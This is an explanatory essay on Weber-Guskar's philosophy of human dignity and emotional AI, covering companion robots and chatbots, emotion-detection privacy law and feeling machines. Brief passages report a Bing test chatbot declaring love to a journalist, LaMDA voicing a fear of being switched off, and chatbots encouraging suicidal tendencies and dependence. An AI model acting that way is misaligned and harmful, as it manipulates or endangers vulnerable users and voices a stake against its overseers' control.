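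Schaber would count the attitude as at most one of several dignities that a person can gain or lose, like that of a judge, and not as human dignity. Weber-Guskar's charge of circularity does not obviously apply to his later view, which explains dignity through the power to exercise and waive rights and not through humiliation. Her other complaint still applies, because the rights and powers could serve the same purpose without the word "dignity". Schaber's view fits the constitution better, though, because a dignity that people can lose is hard to reconcile with the constitution's description of dignity as inviolable.

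### People without a self-image

A newborn baby has no self-image, and a person with advanced dementia may no longer have one. Weber-Guskar says that a dignified life requires at least some self-reflection, will and reason, so on her account neither of them has dignity. She does not make their protection depend on dignity, because she holds that the right to life is independent of the quality of a life. Her premise about the conditions of a good life also applies to every human being, and it gives adults a reason to raise the baby so that she can later develop a self-image. Other people can also help someone do things that belong to her self-image when she can no longer do them alone, for example by dressing a woman with dementia as carefully as she always dressed herself.

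This no longer helps when nothing of the self-image remains. If carers mock a man who doesn't understand the mockery, they wrong him in a way many people would call a violation of his dignity. Stoecker argues in the 2017 volume that such violations can occur even when the person is unaware of them. Weber-Guskar can condemn the mockery on other moral grounds, but it is harder for her to say that it takes away his dignity. The status view has a similar difficulty if dignity requires the ability to exercise one's rights competently. As she and Brandhorst observe, any account based on reason or freedom risks giving dignity only to persons with those capacities and not to all humans.

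Holmer Steinfath, with whom she later organised the conference on time and the good life, would keep both concepts. In *Menschenwürde zwischen universalistischer Moral und spezifischem Lebensideal* (2017), his chapter in the volume, he argues that the status is empty unless one can say what people need it for. His answer is that they need it to live in a certain relation to themselves, in which they have command over themselves and are aware of how fragile that command is. But such an ideal can become too narrow and exclude people, so the status is needed to correct it. Muders, in *Human Dignity as a Value*, similarly finds accounts of dignity as a norm or an attitude seriously incomplete, though not plainly wrong.

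Weber-Guskar does rely on a second element. Her argument about assisted suicide borrows the permission from Schaber and Baumann's status view, and her account of protection begins with a moral claim that all humans have. But she does not have to call either of these dignity. A right to decide about one's own body can support the permission, and the premise about a good life can support the protection. Her difference from Steinfath is therefore partly one of wording. His wording is closer to the constitution, while hers avoids using one word both for something nobody can lose and for something the patients in Oregon feared losing.

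## How did she turn to emotional AI, and what has she concluded?

Weber-Guskar came to AI through her work on online comments. At a 2016 conference in Erlangen on moralism, or excessive moral criticism, she asked whether online journalism and social media encourage it. She gave two more talks on online comments in 2017 and published an article, "Ambivalente Anonymität" ("Ambivalent anonymity"), in 2019. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, she thinks that comments can help readers form political opinions, but that aggressive and denunciatory ones hinder this.

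In June 2018 her focus shifted from how people argue through computers to how people feel about them. Her talk in Tallinn, "Can a Robot Be Your Friend?", is the earliest on AI in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's list. She gave it to the European society for the philosophy of emotions, where she had presented her work on consolation four years earlier. Also in 2018, she reviewed Paula Boddington's book on codes of ethics for AI, and that winter she began teaching AI ethics.

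From June to September 2019, Weber-Guskar was a fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, where she worked on online comments in one research group and on emotions between humans and machines in another. She was also a fellow of the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative that year. At both places she spoke about the concept of human dignity in digital ethics guidelines.

In December 2019, the month she started at Bochum, she gave a keynote in Bayreuth on how to feel about emotional AI "when robot pets and holograms become affective partners". Her 2021 paper has almost the same title but adds chatbots, probably because of the pandemic. One of its examples is Replika, a companion app that half a million people downloaded in April 2020.

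From 2021 to 2024 she was a principal investigator in INTERACT!, a Bochum project in which researchers from the humanities and the social and behavioural sciences studied how messenger services, chatbots and robot co-workers change the way people interact. She also organised a workshop on the ethics of emotion computing with the media scholar Anna Tuschling in 2023, and another in January 2025 with Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg.

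In the introduction to *Gefühle der Zukunft* (2024), Weber-Guskar explains why emotional AI matters to her. She expects it to become part of everyday life, and thinks citizens should decide about its public uses before large companies do. She also writes about the roboticist Maja Matarić, who builds smiling robots to motivate patients in therapy and promotes them enthusiastically. Over coffee after a lecture, however, Matarić called social chatbots very bad for young people. Weber-Guskar says philosophy begins with the question this raises, of why a cheerful machine should be fine for the sick and harmful for the healthy.

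### What affective computing does

Rosalind Picard of MIT founded affective computing, the field that develops emotional AI, in the 1990s and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, their introduction to a journal issue, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar propose a more detailed definition, in which such systems take physiological measurements and relate them to emotions by recognising patterns. This seems too narrow, because typed text is not a physiological measurement, and they observe that social chatbots have mostly detected emotions by analysing text.

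Detecting emotions from faces builds largely on the work of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who divided the face into numbered muscle units. Joy, for example, combines unit 6, which raises the cheeks, and unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the mouth. Newer systems learn from pictures that people have labelled with emotions. Both approaches produce a probability that a face shows joy, fear or another emotion.

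In *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law*, Menges and Weber-Guskar (2025) prefer "detection" to the usual "recognition", which they think implies too much knowledge. People sometimes smile because they are embarrassed or want to sell something, and a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found too little evidence for a reliable link between expressions and emotions. Even an accurate system would detect only that someone is angry, not what the anger is about. In the terms of Weber-Guskar's first book, it would identify the emotion without understanding it.

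### Is it wrong to grow attached to a machine?

In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (2021), Weber-Guskar asks whether anything fundamental is wrong with an emotional relationship with a machine. She discusses three people, all based on real people or events:

- Karen keeps a robot dinosaur, Pleo, because she does not want to shut a real pet in a city flat. When a visiting child breaks it, she is sad and does not want a new one.
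- Cheng lives with Azuma, a hologram of a female character that sends him messages during the day. He misses her when a fault stops the system for a few days.
- Lydia, alone in New York during the lockdown, talks to Replika about her worries and comes out of several weeks of low mood.

All three know what they have bought, and they also have friends or family. Weber-Guskar stipulates that they are healthy, though Lydia's weeks of depression don't quite fit that description. Weber-Guskar leaves aside manipulation by companies and the use of robots to replace human carers so that she can focus on the relationship itself.

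One objection is that such people must be deceiving themselves. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that Paro, a robot seal for care homes, works only if patients are wrong about what it is. If affection requires believing that its object has emotions, and machines have none, Cheng must be wrong about Azuma. Weber-Guskar replies that he may only be imagining that Azuma is fond of him, as readers imagine the feelings of characters in a novel. She borrows this idea from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn.

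Weber-Guskar sees a difficulty with the comparison to fiction: readers put the novel down and cannot change what happens to Anna Karenina, whereas Cheng lives with Azuma every day and the system responds to him. Imagining something all day long is hard to distinguish from deceiving oneself. She therefore adds two further replies. The first is that happy self-deception may be better for a person than an unhappy truth. The second draws on Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this is the best way to predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. As she partly concedes, this explains less than she needs, because a chess player can treat the computer as wanting her queen without being fond of it.

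There may be a simpler answer. Monti et al. (2026), in an article on Replika in the same journal, cite decades of research showing that people apply social rules to technology without consciously believing that the technology is human. If so, Cheng needs neither a false belief nor skill at make-believe. Monti et al. still ask whether it is misleading to encourage people to expect care from something that cannot care.

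Another objection is that a good relationship must be mutual. Weber-Guskar answers that parents have a good relationship with their newborn, even though the baby does not feel for them what they feel for it, and that people can have one with a parakeet. These examples show that the two sides need not have the same emotions, but since babies and parakeets presumably have some feelings, they do not show that one side can have none.

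She bases this on an account of affection as valuing someone or something individually and not just as a means. She thinks one can value a machine in this way as long as one's emotions have the right target. Karen can appropriately be happy because Pleo wags its tail, but not because Pleo is happy. This fits awkwardly with Weber-Guskar's own definition of an affective relationship, which includes being happy when the partner is well off and sad when the partner is not. Karen can enjoy Pleo, but she can't wish it anything for its own sake.

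Weber-Guskar does not claim that relationships with machines are as good as human ones. Machines cannot understand emotions from experience or give anyone moral recognition. They also cannot leave, and she thinks part of the joy of being with another person comes from knowing that the person could leave. Machines can offer entertainment, conversation about the day, a feeling of not being alone and, as long as they have power, constant attention.

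She also considers what these attachments could mean for other people. Suppose a car is about to hit both a child and Karen's robot, and Karen saves the robot. Bernard Williams thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger should not have to stop and justify saving his wife. Weber-Guskar denies that attachment gives Karen a similar excuse, because what we owe to others also depends on what they are, and a child's life matters more than a machine. Living with Pleo may change Karen's inclinations without changing her obligations. This is correct, but if attachment makes people more likely to act wrongly, that is still a reason to be careful about it.

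Finally, someone might object that Karen wastes affection on a robot when she could give it to a lonely neighbour. Weber-Guskar replies that nobody has a right to another person's love, that people may spend their time as they choose, and that a machine may even help someone whom other people have abused. She concludes that there is little reason to object to such relationships, provided people remember how these relationships differ from human ones.

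### Replika, and the evidence since

Weber-Guskar examined a single chatbot in "Reflecting Replika" (2022), a chapter on whether we can have a good affective relationship with a chatbot. It appeared in a volume on social robotics and the good life. At a 2021 conference, she had challenged what she called the "myth of mutuality".

She returned to the comparison with fiction in a 2023 commentary on the theory that people treat social robots as depictions, like characters in a film. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the theory predicts that people will have the kind of emotions they have at the cinema, but some people's emotions towards robots move them to act, as emotions about real things do. For example, someone who is fond of a robot may step in to protect it, which a cinema audience would not do for a character. The commentary suggests two ways to explain this without giving up the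 theory. Her more recent talks, with titles such as "Is it all just a game?" (March 2025), refer to "alternative" relationships as well as fictitious ones, so she seems to doubt that fiction covers every case.

Research on users supports parts of her view. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar cite studies in which social chatbots reduced loneliness and sometimes helped with mild mental health problems. They also report that chatbots have encouraged suicidal tendencies, made users dependent and worsened psychoses, but their two references for psychosis are weak. The title of one, a 2023 article, is only a question about whether chatbots will generate delusions, and the title of the other is about reducing loneliness and suicide.

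The 2021 paper is explicitly about healthy people and leaves contingent consequences aside, so the harms do not refute it. But they make its conclusion less useful as practical advice, because companies that sell companion apps do not limit their customers to healthy people with full social lives. The paper also concerns systems whose only function is social. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of companion and assistant chatbots, suggests that language models may be blurring the line between the two. A person who opens a chatbot to draft a letter and ends up discussing her divorce did not choose a companion as Lydia did.

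### Dignity and emotion data

In 2021 Weber-Guskar also wrote about whether AI threatens to violate human dignity in new ways, in a volume in honour of Ralf Stoecker. She examines four areas in which people use AI. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that neither extensive advertising and persuasion nor the use of data about people in itself violates dignity, though she does not rule out every threat from AI. This restraint is useful because an advertisement that plays on loneliness may be manipulative, and a database may invade privacy, without either violating anyone's dignity.

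Her work with Leonhard Menges of the University of Salzburg deals directly with privacy. They start from a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law since 2018, which does not list emotions among its "special categories" of data. These categories include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The rules for other personal data, such as which student cycles to university, are much less strict, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

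Menges and Weber-Guskar argue that personal emotion data belongs there, for two main reasons. One is that some of it already falls into a listed category. Persistent low mood is part of depression, and reliably reacting to a candidate's posters with anger and fear is, on their broad understanding, part of a political opinion. It would be arbitrary to protect a diagnosis of depression but not data about the low mood itself. This reason covers only patterns, since a single sad expression is not depression. A system would have to follow the same person over time, and for political opinions its operator would also have to know what the person was looking at.

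Their other reason, which applies more broadly, starts from why they think the special categories deserve protection: strangers can use such information to discriminate against people, and people shape relationships by choosing whom to tell. Someone might tell a friend, but not a colleague, that visiting her sick grandfather disgusts her and that she is ashamed of this. One objection is that almost any information could serve these purposes. They reply that the likelihood matters. Nobody in Europe currently discriminates against students for cycling, for example. The reply is good in principle, but their examples illustrate possible misuses of emotion data without showing how often they happen.

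Menges and Weber-Guskar see no need for special protection when the data is anonymous. A camera in a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London, for example, is said to detect the emotions of passers-by. Such a system can register a smile without registering whose it is. They accept that combining large data sets could often re-identify people, but point out that the GDPR does not count very elaborate methods of doing so.

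Others are less satisfied with technical protection. Chowdhary, Shore Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI’s Privacy Harms*, reviewed the literature and concluded that such measures address some concerns but leave key ones in place. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional Privacy*, a Leiden dissertation, argues that existing accounts of informational privacy do not fully capture one kind of harm. People often express emotions on purpose, and a fully working detector would take away their control over what they express. If a shop assistant wore glasses that revealed the irritation behind a customer's polite smile, the customer would lose that control even if the glasses stored nothing and the assistant never learned her name.

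### What European law now covers

Emotion data is still not a special category. *EU law and emotion data* (2023), by Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, also pointed out this gap, and *When minds are turned into data* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) presents a proposal to add "mind data" to the list. Some emotion data may already qualify. *„Don’t be so emotional“*, from BvD, a German association of data protection officers, recommends deciding case by case, depending for example on whether a system processes faces in a way that identifies people.

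The larger change is the EU's AI Act, the first EU law to deal specifically with emotion recognition. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Menges and Weber-Guskar suggest that their arguments can justify the ban and might help to extend it. The ban does not currently apply to the billboard or to a supermarket that watches its customers' faces. According to PYMNTS, the legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar argues that the act provides less protection than the European Parliament originally wanted. The act's definition of emotion recognition also depends on biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed messages.

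The ban goes further than the 2025 paper's argument in one respect. Data in special categories may be processed with explicit consent, but an employer may not scan employees' faces for boredom even if they all agree. An argument from privacy does not obviously support this, because people may give up their privacy if they want to. The argument must add that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

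### *Gefühle der Zukunft*

Weber-Guskar's book brings these subjects together for general readers, in four chapters arranged by whose feelings are at stake.

| Chapter | Subject | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| My feelings | Apps and sensors that track heartbeat, skin and temperature | Whether measuring oneself leads to self-knowledge |
| Your feelings | Detection for warnings, advertising and surveillance | Reliability, privacy and autonomy |
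| Our feelings | Social chatbots, from the 1960s program ELIZA to Replika | Illusion, fiction and new kinds of relationship |
| AI feelings? | Computer models of emotions, and consciousness | Whether anyone should try to build machines that feel |

In the first chapter she considers how such systems could help people and what people should not unlearn. Someone who checks an app to see whether she is tense may gradually lose the ability to notice it unaided, and become a little estranged from herself. The third chapter includes the section "Not one for everything, but something for many", which fits her earlier view that machines can add to human relationships without replacing them.

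She had to revise a premise while working on the book. When she began planning it in spring 2023, she thought the public debate about feelings and AI focused on the wrong technology. People were excited about ChatGPT and similar language models, which developers had built only to process language, while affective computing, the field that deals with emotions, received little attention. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which had an expressive voice with a charming laugh and could respond to signs of emotion in a user's face through the camera. Weber-Guskar writes that she had expected language models and affective computing to merge, but not so quickly.

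Her original premise was true of the developers' intentions but less true of the models' behavior. A system can affect people's emotions without a camera or a voice. As she recounts, a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and he found the conversation one of the most bewildering experiences of his career.

The book reached an audience beyond universities even before it won the Tractatus prize. She presented it in Salzburg, Hamburg, Cologne and Zurich in 2024, and in June 2025 read from it in three libraries in Thuringia for the state's centre for political education. The bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, has a sample of the book on its website.

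In a later introduction, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar are wary of grand predictions. They think affective computing has become part of many ordinary products and ties people to their devices in small but lasting ways, but has not led to the total control and manipulation that critics feared.

### Why not build machines that feel?

Weber-Guskar ends the last chapter of her book by opposing attempts to develop feeling machines. The chapter's subtitle refers to the difference between function and experience, and to "our responsibility beyond feasibility". A program can model what fear does, such as making an agent avoid danger, without anything feeling afraid. She and Tuschling mention a robot for a mission to Mars whose designers built in a kind of "fear" to make it cautious. This caution protects the owners' expensive equipment without the robot having to experience fear.

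Her other claims suggest a case against building machines with real feelings. She thinks that most applications only need a system to detect and simulate emotions, so it makes no difference to them whether the system feels anything. But real feelings would matter a great deal morally. In her 2021 paper she denies that present machines have moral claims on us, partly because they have no emotions. If a machine could suffer, this reason would no longer hold, and its makers would be responsible for a being they had no pressing need to create.

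The argument works best against people who set out to build such a machine, and at present few do. Feelings could also arise in a system built for something else, which would be harder to address. Weber-Guskar mentions the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who hired a lawyer for the language model LaMDA after it produced statements about a deep fear of being switched off. She also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that, strictly speaking, one cannot rule out consciousness developing in a language model. To guard against this, developers would need a way to tell whether a system feels anything. Her own distinction shows why that is difficult, since they can test how a system functions but not whether it has experiences.
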